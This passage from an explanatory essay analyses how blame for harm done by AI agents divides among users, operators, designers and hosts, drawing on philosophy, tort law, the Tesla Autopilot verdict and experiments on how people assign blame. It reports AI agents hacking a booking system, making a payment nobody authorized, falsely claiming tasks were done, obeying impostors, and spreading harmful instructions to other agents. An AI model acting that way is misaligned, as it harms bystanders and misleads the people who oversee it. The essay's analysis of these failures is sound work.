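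But people can be to blame for harm they didn't intend. The collector gave the agent a credit card and the power to hire strangers, and could have insisted on approving each job. Each worker could see only one part of the plan, but the collector could have seen all of it. A single job might have revealed little, but a locksmith, a driver and an address the collector didn't recognize should together have made the collector ask questions. The locksmith also had reason to be suspicious if the customer never appeared and couldn't prove that the house was theirs.

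If the collector did check and the agent disguised the jobs convincingly, the collector may be blameless, and the designer has to explain why its model lied and stole. Krook also considers an anonymous user, where nobody can establish what the user wanted. The victim may then be left without an answer, but someone may still be guilty. When a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, the number of agents and workers in between doesn't reduce the user's blame.

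### What users can't see

The people in these cases set up their own agents, and one was a professional. Most users know much less. Like the furniture shop's customer, they see little besides the reply, and may learn what an agent did only if it tells them. The Next Web mentions that Engadget's writer asked whether Bird was supposed to rule out hacking when requesting a gym class. AI companies often advertise agents by showing them making bookings. A user who does what the advertisement shows has good reason to expect that the agent won't attack anyone, and the company that advertised that use has little excuse for not testing it.

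But users' knowledge can change. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (February 2026) described Chris Boyd, a software engineer whose agent had been sending him a daily news digest. After he gave it access to his messages, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. As people hear more such stories, it becomes harder for them to say they didn't know an agent could do this, though they may still not know which of their own requests are dangerous.

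After the gym story, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency responsible for cyber security, advised users to give agents only low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and keep a person involved to approve the agents' actions, especially where other people might be affected (ASD, 2026). Most people can limit an agent's access, but approving its actions is harder. A request to cancel a named stranger's place would have alarmed almost anybody, but an agent might instead ask for permission to "test the cancelReservation call", which many users would approve without understanding it. Approval gives users real control only if the designer makes the agent describe its actions in terms they can follow.

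Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that responsibility tends to move towards whoever receives a service, because that person is free to refuse it. On this view, a user who has accepted the terms of service becomes responsible for using the agent safely, and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs. Burgess admits that people often agree to such terms without much thought and then forget them.

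The freedom to refuse is a good reason to hold people responsible for risks they understand, but a much weaker one when the company knows the risks and the user sees only a long document and a button. Burgess himself allows that a provider's negligence could shift the balance of blame. Terms can settle who pays when the user and the company disagree, but they can't make a user foresee something that only the company's tests could have shown. They also don't bind people who never agreed to them. The stranger on the gym's waitlist had no contract with OpenClaw or Anthropic, but could still reasonably expect an answer from anyone whose carelessness made them lose their place.

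## How can responsibility be divided among them?

If Bird's account is right, he, Anthropic, the creator of OpenClaw and the booking company all contributed to a stranger losing a place in the gym class. None of them controlled the whole sequence, and each can blame the other three. This is known as the problem of many hands, and it arises often with AI agents.

Kiener thinks responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it, so he would have all four answer to the stranger in full. Each of them can give a full explanation, but compensation and repairs have to be divided, because a victim should be compensated only once and a repair that is everybody's job often doesn't get done.

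### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a way to measure how far an outcome depended on each party. People usually treat causation as all or nothing. Each person who votes for the winner of an election is a cause of the victory, whether the count is eleven to none or six to five, but each of those votes matters more in the closer election.

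They measure the difference by counting the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on one party's act. If that number is *k*, the party's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(*k* + 1). A party whose act was not a cause scores 0. In the 6–5 election, any of the six majority voters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch sides first, so each voter scores 1/6.

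In the bunk bed case, suppose that any one of three checks would have prevented the broken arm. The model company could have trained the model not to judge the safety of furniture it can't see, the shop could have sent the question to its staff, and the customer could have asked someone to inspect the bed. None of them did. Each party's check would have been enough without any other change, so *k* is 0 for each party and each scores 1.

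Permissions can also be set up so that any one of them is enough. Suppose an agent may delete the shop's order records if the designer's default settings, the shop's configuration or an employee's instruction allows it. All three allow it, and the agent deletes the records. If the designer alone had refused, the agent would still have deleted them. The deletion would depend on the designer's permission only if the other two were removed, so *k* is 2 and the designer scores 1/3, as do the shop and the employee. If the agent had needed any two of the three permissions, each party would have scored 1/2.

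The scores add up to 3 for the bed and, by coincidence, to 1 for the records. They need not add up to 1 because each measures how close the outcome came to depending on one party, not that party's share of a fixed total. A court could divide each score by the total to get percentages, but every party would then get a third in both cases, which would erase the difference that Chockler and Halpern set out to measure.

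The same arithmetic shows a weakness of backup checks. If all three parties had checked the bed, each check would have scored only 1/3 for the child's safety, because either of the others would have been enough. A shop manager could reasonably think her check hardly mattered. But if all three reason this way and skip their checks, each omission scores 1 for the injury.

### Why the score is not a measure of blame

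The customer has the same degree of responsibility for the broken arm as the model company, although the company knew far more about the model. Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame* that takes account of what a person believed beforehand. It is the average of the person's degrees of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

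Suppose the shop's manager thought there was a four-in-five chance that the model company had trained the model to decline questions like the one about the bolt, and did not expect the customer to check anything. Her omission scores 0 if she was right and 1 if she was wrong, so her degree of blame is 1/5. The family's lawyer could reply that the company had plainly stated in its documentation that the model would answer such questions. If blame is measured by what she should have believed, her degree of blame is 1.

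Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had, so even this measure is not moral blame. If two managers had the same beliefs, one who skipped the check to save money would get the same number as one who skipped it because the staff were dealing with a fire.

The degree of responsibility has two further drawbacks. It falls as more people than necessary give permission. In an election won by 1,001 votes to none, each voter scores 1/501. Similarly, a company could lower its score for a deletion by getting more people to sign off on it. The score also depends on how much detail investigators include. If they learn that the agent read the employee's instruction first and never looked at the other two permissions, the employee's score can rise from 1/3 to 1 while the others fall to 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a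 refinement that also takes into account what is normal, since people more readily call an unusual act a cause.

The scores are therefore most useful to engineers and investigators, who can use them to find out which single changes would have prevented the harm, before anyone decides who should have made those changes.

### When is a precaution due?

Economists who study accident law usually call a person careless for omitting a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The expected harm prevented is the size of the harm multiplied by how much the precaution reduces its probability.

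Suppose the furniture shop's agent gives four dangerous answers a year, one in ten of them leads to an injury, and an injury costs $50,000 on average. The expected harm is $20,000 a year. The shop should send safety questions to staff, because that would cost $5,000 a year and prevent three-quarters of the harm, or $15,000. It need not pay more than forty people to read every conversation, which would cost over a million dollars.

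What one party should do depends on what the others already do. A second filter that costs $8,000 a year and also stops three-quarters of the harm that reaches it would be worth buying if the shop had no other protection. But once staff handle the safety questions, only $5,000 of expected harm remains, and the filter would prevent $3,750 of that.

The test can also give different answers for the designer and the operator. If five thousand similar shops use the same model, the expected harm is $100 million a year. Suppose the model company could halve that harm by spending $10 million on better training. That would prevent $50 million of harm in the first year, so the company should do it. For a single shop, the same improvement is worth only $10,000 a year, so no shop would pay for it alone.

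These calculations require figures that people often don't have, and they put a price on a child's arm. They also don't settle who should pay when everyone has taken every precaution they should have and somebody still gets hurt.

### Accidents in which nobody was careless

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose that the maker should pay when neither the operator nor the victim was careless, even if the robot had no defect. They call this *manufacturer residual liability*. By "operator" they mean anyone who uses a robot for some activity, whether a business or a private user. If only the operator or only the victim was careless, that party bears the loss. If both were careless, the operator may pay everything, the victim may get nothing, or they may share the loss, depending on which version of negligence law the rule is combined with.

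They choose the maker in order to encourage research that could prevent accidents. A court can tell whether an operator ignored an alarm, but it can hardly tell whether a company should have spent another year improving its software. The law therefore can't do much to encourage research by punishing companies for doing too little of it, but it can make them pay for the accidents that research would have prevented.

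In their model, the expected harm is (*wz*/*r*) × *p* × *L*. Here *w* is how much the operator uses the robot, *z* is how much the victim does the activity that exposes them to it, *p* is the chance of an accident given the care both take, *L* is the loss, and *r* is the maker's spending on research. Suppose the expected harm from one kind of robot is 100/*r*, with both harm and *r* in millions of dollars. If the maker spends $5 million on research, the expected harm is $20 million. At $10 million the harm is $10 million, and at $20 million it is $5 million. The combined cost of research and harm is lowest, at $20 million, when the maker spends $10 million. A maker that never pays for accidents will spend as little as it can, but one that pays for them has a selfish reason to spend $10 million.

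The maker can pass some of the cost on to operators by charging for each mile or operation, which gives them a reason not to overuse the robot. Guerra and colleagues doubt that operators could pass costs to makers as easily, because a robot's safety is harder to observe than its mileage.

For AI agents, the rule would have the following results, if the victim took proper care.

| How the agent works | How the operator could be careless | Who pays if the operator was careless | Who pays if nobody was |
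|---|---|---|---|
| It asks before each step | Approving a step that a reasonable person would refuse | The operator | The maker |
| The operator only supervises it | Ignoring its warnings, or using it for work it wasn't designed for | The operator | The maker |
| It runs alone, with no operator control | No way left to be careless | – | The maker |

The rule doesn't change as the agent becomes more autonomous, but operators have fewer ways to be careless, so makers pay for more of the accidents. Few agents belong in the bottom row, however, because Guerra and colleagues count even routine maintenance, or keeping a robot indoors in bad weather, as control. The furniture shop's agent answered customers without supervision, but the shop had chosen to let it discuss safety and could have been careless in doing so.

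Nobody has tried the rule in practice. It assumes a competitive market and treats the maker as one company, whereas an agent may combine one firm's model with another's software. OpenClaw is free, so its creator can't pass on the cost of accidents through the price. The rule also gives makers a reason to record what operators do, to prove them careless. Guerra and colleagues welcome this, since makers can collect such evidence more easily than victims. But a maker that keeps the records and saves money whenever the operator is found at fault could easily turn operators into the moral crumple zones that Elish described.

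A more serious problem is that under the rule the maker pays nothing if the operator was careless. This doesn't matter in the model, because the threat of having to pay makes every operator careful, but real drivers are sometimes careless despite that threat.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and was looking for it on the floor when he ran a stop sign at 65 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family, who also sued Tesla.

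Tesla blamed McGee and argued that no driver-assistance system of this kind could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to make sure drivers paid attention. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the verdict suggests that the jury agreed with the plaintiffs.

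Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that the jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) breaks this down into $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed 33% of each sum, about $19.5 million and $23.1 million, or $42.6 million together. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant, so the verdict did not make him pay the remaining $86.4 million of the losses.

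Percentages of fault have to add up to 100, unlike Chockler and Halpern's scores. If the plaintiffs were right about the design, McGee and Tesla would each score 1, because either could have prevented the crash, McGee by watching the road or Tesla by blocking Autopilot there. The jury compared how badly each had behaved. It had no formula for this, and another jury might have split the fault evenly.

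The effect of splitting fault by percentage depends on who is suing. Marquette University Law School points out that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing from Tesla, even if the jury judged the company just as harshly.

More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages, which the jury did not reduce by McGee's share of the blame. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the driver was primarily responsible and that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible. The first argument is weak, because Tesla could have behaved very badly even if the driver was more to blame. As Hanson Bridgett explains, the jury had to consider what Tesla knew about the danger and how serious its misconduct was. It is fairer to question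 whether the evidence about Tesla's conduct justified $200 million.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The effect of that limit depends on how fault is divided, because three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages is about $128 million, while three times the full $129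 million would be more than the jury awarded. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief supporting Tesla, listed the appeal as pending that summer.

McGee would have had to pay all the damages under Guerra and colleagues' rule alone, because he was careless and the victims were not. Tesla might still have been liable under ordinary product liability law if a court found the car defective. The jury's approach suits this crash better because Tesla could expect some drivers to look away, and a rule that excused it whenever they did would give it no reason to design for inattentive drivers.

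### Where did the agent leave the task?

A jury can compare the fault of a driver and a carmaker because both had clear jobs, but people may disagree about what an AI agent's job was. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

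In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts handle such cases by finding where the agent departed from what the person had authorized. Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction and matches each to rules courts already use.

| Kind of interaction | Yao's example | Existing rules it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the person controls every step | A search engine query | Defective products and missing warnings |
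| Collaborative planning: the person sets a goal and the agent plans the steps, or the agent advises and the person acts | The Davos sponsorship; lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | Independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Autonomous drift: the agent changes its own subgoals or acts without checking back | A companion chatbot that gradually starts to encourage self-harm | Employees who go off on business of their own, and strict product liability |

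The categories apply to stages of an interaction, so one incident can fall into several. When the owner of the agent MJ Rathbun told it to find and fix bugs, that was collaborative planning. The agent also published an attack on Scott Shambaugh without asking anyone, which fits Yao's description of drift.

Yao points out that everyone involved can foresee that agents will sometimes go wrong. That may be enough to show that each of them had to take care, but it doesn't help a court divide the fault among them. The record of an interaction can help, because it shows what the person requested, what the agent proposed and which steps it took without asking.

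The comparison with employees could, on its own, leave someone harmed by an agent's drift with nobody to sue. Yao avoids this by adding strict product liability, which lets the victim sue the company that made the agent.

The hard part is deciding what someone authorized. Heyneman wanted to get into Davos, and Yao concedes that ordinary language about authority can support either answer in a case like this. Yao would resolve it by asking whether the agent ever asked Heyneman to decide on the sponsorship. It didn't, which counts in Heyneman's favor. But if courts always used this test, designers could protect themselves by making agents request approval for everything, even in terms users can't understand.

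Yao would also hold designers to a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent must check its limits, disclose what it doesn't know, confirm its plans with people as it works, and keep a log that investigators can use. The log is useful only if it's accurate, and agents don't always report their own actions correctly.

### Owners, strangers and the people who deploy

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The team ran six agents through OpenClaw, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could use email and the chat service Discord, run commands without restriction, and rewrite its own instructions.

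In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. One agent was supposed to protect a confidential message but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly verifying that the message was gone. A log containing only the agent's own account would mislead a court in such a case, so investigators need records from the machine itself.

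The study also divides the roles differently. The *provider* supplies the model. The *owner* sets up an agent and can change its permissions. A *non-owner* is anyone else who talks to the agent, and agents sometimes obeyed non-owners who had no authority over them. The research team deployed all the agents and had made many of the choices about their access. The person instructing an agent, its owner and the organization deploying it can therefore be three different parties, and a fourth may have trained the model.

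Suppose a company gives each of its employees an agent. A stranger emails Anna's agent, pretends to be Anna, and gets it to send him a colleague's medical records. The stranger is plainly to blame, but he may be impossible to find. Anna never gave the instruction, so she is at fault only if she could have restricted whom the agent obeyed and carelessly didn't. If the company let every agent read personnel files and gave employees no way to change this, it is more responsible than Anna, who had the least control. The provider is also more responsible than she is if it sold the model for office work without testing whether it would obey impostors.

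*Agents of Chaos* is better evidence that such failures can happen than of how often they do, because the researchers were trying to cause them and reported selected cases. The agents were also less independent than the title suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act alone.

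### When agents set off other agents

Shapira and colleagues saw some of the failures spread, as agents passed unsafe practices to one another and shared libelous claims. Outside the laboratory, a social network for AI agents called Moltbook registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks.

The person whose check would have prevented the most harm may be the one who could foresee the least of it. Suppose one agent picks up a harmful instruction, such as to forward every password it finds, and each agent that receives it passes it on to two more. After ten rounds, 2,047 agents have it. The owner of the first agent could have stopped everything with one check, and so scores 1 for all the harm. An owner in the last round scores 1 for what their own agent did and 0 for the rest. But the first owner could hardly have known what powers the two-thousandth agent would have, while that agent's owner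 could have known exactly.

If each agent receives the instruction from several others, the senders' responsibility scores shrink. When three agents send it and any one message would have been enough, each sender scores 1/3 for the harm the receiving agent does. With a hundred senders, each scores 1/100. Every owner could then truthfully say that their own agent's message made no difference.

A better way to assign responsibility here is to compare what precautions would cost each party. Suppose two thousand owners could each block the instruction with a $50 filter, for $100,000 in total, while the company that hosts their conversations could block it for everyone for $5,000. The host should block it, even though it didn't build the agents or give them any task. The host is a fourth party, besides the designer, the operator and the user, and it may be the only one that can see the instruction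 spreading.

Guerra and colleagues' rule is hard to apply when nobody was careless and the agents came from different makers, because it assigns the remaining loss to a single maker. Yao's method is also harder to use in such cases, since a court would have to combine logs from several companies, each with a reason to blame the others.

An owner can't control what other people's agents send, but can often decide whose instructions their own agent will follow. Suppose a supplier's agent tells the furniture shop's agent to cancel a hundred orders, and it does. The supplier has to explain the message, the shop has to explain why its agent followed a supplier's instructions, and the model company has to explain why the agent couldn't tell a supplier from its owner. Agents can also make each other more cautious. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents coordinated over suspicious requests,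 so cutting every connection between agents would remove a safeguard as well as a danger.

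## Whom do people blame, and does the system's autonomy change it?

Jurors, journalists and customers mostly rely on intuition to assign blame, and seldom calculate degrees of responsibility or compare the costs of precautions. Psychologists study this intuition by giving people short stories about accidents and asking how much they blame each party. If two groups read stories that differ in one detail, such as whether a machine chose its own steps, the difference in their answers shows how much that detail affects blame.

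Research on this question began with robots and cars. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) found that when a robot was more autonomous, people gave it more of the credit and blame and gave less to themselves and other people. In a later experiment described by NC State, participants usually blamed the robot when they read that it was autonomous and a human was only monitoring it.

Awad and colleagues (2020) studied cars in which a person and a machine share control. When only one of them made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one. When both did, participants blamed the human more. This fits the idea that drivers serve as moral crumple zones, but the pattern may not be general. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, review later studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the systems more than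 the humans.

People can blame a machine even if it doesn't act on its own. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared car warning systems that only advise the driver. Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the warning system if the system used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical. The word "AI" may therefore affect blame even when the system can't control the car.

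### Henry Brown and the bank

Carro and Lagnado ran the most detailed recent experiments on autonomy and blame. They recruited British and American adults online, 50 for the first experiment and about 160 for each of the other four. In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a general-purpose AI system, which millions of people use, to "generate money quickly". The system decides to hack hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars.

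Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so a participant could assign full blame to every party.

In the first experiment, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and Brown 45. When they explained their ratings, 26% of the explanations mentioned intentions or foresight, 20% mentioned autonomy, and 18% mentioned that somebody had broken a rule. The later experiments varied the story, with these average blame ratings:

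| What happens in the story | User | AI | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | – |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | – |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | – |
| Brown orders the hacking; the designer's tests had revealed the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money; the designer had not tested enough | 36 | 68 | 82 |
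| Brown asks for money; the story describes the AI as two parts | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (tool that acts) | – |

When Brown left the means to the AI, participants blamed him 37 points less and the AI about 26 points more. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no further difference, so they blamed a system with limited autonomy as much as one that had decided for itself to seek power.

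However, people may blame Brown less for reasons that have little to do with autonomy. In the first row of the table, he is described as malicious and orders a crime, while in the second he makes an innocent request. People would blame him less in the second case even if the AI were a simple tool. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a story in which Brown orders a theft but leaves the method to the AI.

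Another experiment reversed the roles: the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told him to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at 87, the same as when he gave that order himself. When the AI told him only to generate money and he chose hacking, his blame was rated at 94 and the AI's at 26. An AI that made the same choice was rated at 74, so people blamed a machine heavily for a crime, but less than they blamed a person.

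None of these stories has one human instructing another, so they can't show whether people blame someone who uses an AI less than someone who uses a human assistant. But Carro and Lagnado cite an earlier experiment with two humans, in which participants generally saw the one who carried out the act as its main cause. When an AI carried out an explicit order, participants instead chose the human who gave it. Carro and Lagnado suggest the results differ because a human assistant could have refused.

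### What happens when the designer enters the story

Adding a careless designer seemed to reduce the blame Brown received. When his request was innocent, participants rated the designer's blame at 82 and Brown's at 36, down from 50 without the designer. The AI's rating did not change significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human to the story affects how people judge the other humans, but not how they judge the machine.

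The evidence for this is fairly weak. The fall in Brown's blame barely reached statistical significance, and it did not differ significantly from the change in the AI's blame. The stories also differed in more than the designer. Only the one without the designer mentioned that Brown wanted money for a political campaign, which may have made him look worse. In the first experiment, which also left out the campaign, his blame was 45, so the designer may have lowered it by about nine points instead of thirteen. But people blamed Brown less in the story with the designer even though it added that he went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have made them blame him more.

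The last row of the table suggests another explanation. Perhaps any fuller account of what happened between a request and the harm makes the request seem less important. The story in that row adds no designer or other wrongdoer. It only explains that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the hacking, and a tool, which carried it out. Yet Brown's blame was only 28, lower than when the story included a careless designer. If this explanation is right, a lawyer defending a user could help their client just by describing the software in detail. This would probably not work for a user who had ordered a crime, because Brown's blame stayed at about 90 in every version where he did so.

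Participants also thought the designer could have foreseen the hacking. When the designer's tests had revealed the danger, participants rated its foresight at 81, above the 71 they gave Brown, who had ordered the crime. The designer could not have known that this user would attack this bank. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants had general foresight in mind, meaning an expectation that some such harm would happen. Many ordinary people may therefore agree with the philosophers who think general foresight is enough for blame.

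People also blame designers for manipulative chatbots. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), 22 participants held the company responsible for a chatbot that pretended to have authority, 8 named the model and 2 named the user. When the chatbot flattered users excessively, 6 participants held the user responsible, and one complained that users "just blindly trust" the model.

### The person who works beside the machine

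In other experiments, people blamed a human more when the human worked with an AI instead of another person. For *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to imagine approving bank loans with either a colleague or an AI system. In the scenario, an audit then found that the team had discriminated against applicants. Participants rated their own responsibility from 0 ("I am not responsible") to 100 ("I am responsible"). The average was 41 with a colleague and 48 with an AI. In three more experiments, with 602, 296 and 601 people, the difference was 9 to 14 points. It appeared whether participants judged themselves or somebody else, and whether the mistake was serious or trivial.

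Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see the AI as less autonomous. In their second experiment, participants rated the human as more autonomous than the AI, and this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the difference in responsibility. But the experimenters measured how autonomous the AI seemed without varying it, so something else could explain both the autonomy and the responsibility ratings.

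These results and Carro and Lagnado's can both be right because the studies made different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado compared a user with the AI, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared people who had an AI teammate with people who had a human one. In the first loan experiment, participants who worked with an AI put slightly more than half of the responsibility on it, but they would have put more on a human colleague.

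The stories and the scales differed too. Brown's story stated that the AI chose the crime, whereas the loan stories never revealed who had made the mistake, so participants had to guess. With a single slider, they could take responsibility off the AI only by giving it to the human. Separate scales would have let them blame both or neither.

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports a similar result for a war story. In the study, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read a version of Sparrow's case, in which a general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory and its pilot kills surrendering soldiers instead. Participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI than when it was human, and the effect was moderately large in all three countries. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but still rated its responsibility above the scale's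 midpoint on average. Sparrow expected people to resist the idea that a machine could be morally responsible, but these participants mostly did not.

Owners may also get more blame than their machines. Washington and Friedman (2025), in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, told 179 Americans about an attack on a man who had walked into someone's gated backyard. When the man was an elderly neighbor with dementia, participants blamed a robot's owner about one point more than the robot on a seven-point scale. The results for dogs and their owners were similar. But when the attacker was a human security guard, participants blamed the guard 1.6 points more than the employer. When the intruder was a criminal, they praised the robot more than its owner.

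So people seem to judge robots more like dogs than like employees, as Darling and others have recommended for other reasons. This doesn't explain why Brown got less blame than the AI he used. Perhaps people expect an owner to keep a robot under control but don't expect this of one user among millions. If so, the human's role could matter as much as the machine's autonomy.

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 adults aged 18 to 35 one of three versions of a story in which a legal recommendation underweighted mitigating information. In versions where the AI did more of the work, participants rated the human reviewer less responsible and the AI more responsible, on a scale from 1 to 7.

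| What the AI did | What the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched and organized documents | Weighed the evidence and wrote the recommendation | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Made a recommendation and gave reasons | Could inspect the evidence and revise or reject it | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Did most of the analysis | Looked for obvious procedural errors and confirmed it | 3.9 | 4.8 |

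Participants held the reviewer in the last row, who had little real control, the least responsible. At least in this story, people did not turn the last human in the process into a crumple zone. The middle row is more worrying, because participants excused part of the reviewer's failure even though that reviewer could have rejected the AI's recommendation. Liu and Li warn that the three versions changed the AI's work, the reviewer's authority and the chances to step in at once, so nobody can tell which of these mattered.

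*Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025) surveyed 321 people about everyday decisions that people share with an AI. Carro and Lagnado summarize the result as a tendency to hold the AI more responsible. Studies of medicine and farming have found that people blame the machine equally or less, so results from one setting may not apply in another.

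### From survey answers to verdicts

These results may matter to courts. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, and a jury like the one in the Benavides case has to express its sense of fault in percentages. The experiments suggest that jurors will be willing to blame designers who skipped safety tests and may excuse users who made an innocent request.

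But Carro and Lagnado's participants were paid less than a pound to read a few paragraphs, while a juror hears evidence for days and then argues about it with other jurors, so the experiments are better evidence of people's first reactions than of verdicts. They also leave out the arguments over facts that take up most of a real trial. The story states that the designer's testing was inadequate, whereas in court the designer would probably dispute it.

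The wording of a story can also affect people's answers. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports that describing an AI in language normally used for agents changes how much responsibility people assign to it and to its makers. Brown's story repeatedly uses such language. The AI "took the initiative" and "figured out on its own" how to make money, and these phrases may explain some of the blame the AI received. A company that wants to avoid blame has an incentive to describe its product as making its own decisions.

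This is a danger because an AI cannot pay damages or apologize in any meaningful way. In the war story, participants assigned about as much total responsibility to the general and the AI pilot as to the general and a human pilot. This supports Danaher's prediction that people will still want somebody to blame when a machine does the harm. If much of that blame goes to the machine, the people who sent it out may escape some of the blame they deserve. Or the public may blame a general or an engineer who took every reasonable precaution. Surveys can show that either outcome is likely, but judging it a mistake requires an independent view of who deserves blame.

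That view can't be derived from average ratings. Philosophers who base responsibility on people's practices can give these studies more weight than other philosophers do, but even they usually accept that a whole population can blame the wrong person.

### Do people feel responsible for what they delegate?

People who use AI systems also judge themselves, which may affect how careful they are. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) separated an immediate feeling of control from a considered judgment. They measured the feeling using people's tendency to underestimate the time between an action and its effect when they cause the effect on purpose.

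In their second experiment, 47 people played a simple game. They pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved that way and won or lost points. The players underestimated the time between pressing the key and hearing the computer, but not the time between the computer's command and the ghost's movement. They seem to have felt in control of the computer's command, but not of the final outcome. It made no difference whether they had chosen the direction.

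Their considered judgments were different. Players mostly said they had caused the ghost to move when they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they had not when they had pressed the space bar, which made the computer pick a direction at random. This doesn't necessarily show that vague instructions make people feel less responsible, because the players were right that chance had picked the direction. An AI agent with a vague goal doesn't pick its steps at random, and its user can often guess what they might be. The players also nearly always chose the winning direction when they could, so the experiment reveals little about how people feel when their instructions hurt someone.

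In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. The cadets said they felt less responsible when they worked with an AI, but an indirect measure of their sense of control rose when the decision was morally difficult. Unlike the players of the ghost game, the cadets made the final decision themselves, which may be why their sense of control did not disappear.

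Whether people accept blame may depend on whether the mistake is real. In the loan experiments, where people only imagined a mistake, they accepted more responsibility if their teammate was an AI. But in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely tended to take credit for their correct answers and blame the AI for their errors. Prompting them to reflect on their decisions reduced this bias.

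Some people may bring in an AI partly because it makes them feel less responsible. In the experiment in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants decided how much money to give to somebody else. Those who involved an AI gave significantly less, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. This fits the finding by Köbis and colleagues that people cheat more when they can give a machine a vague goal. But participants chose whether to use the AI, so some may have decided to give little before they chose to involve it.

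Even people who accept responsibility may not act on it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on when drivers would take back control of a self-driving car. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility, but those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. Respondents' sense of control had no significant effect on whether they intended to step in.

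Users sometimes realize only afterwards that they wanted more control. Students who tried a general-purpose agent in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) rated most of its work as successful, but some regretted that it had acted without their permission. One admitted starting to send something but still expected the agent to pause before the irreversible step. A pause then would let users refuse. It would also make them think about their own part in the result, which Didion and colleagues recommend because the feeling of control does not reliably remind people of it.

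## Whom does the law hold liable?

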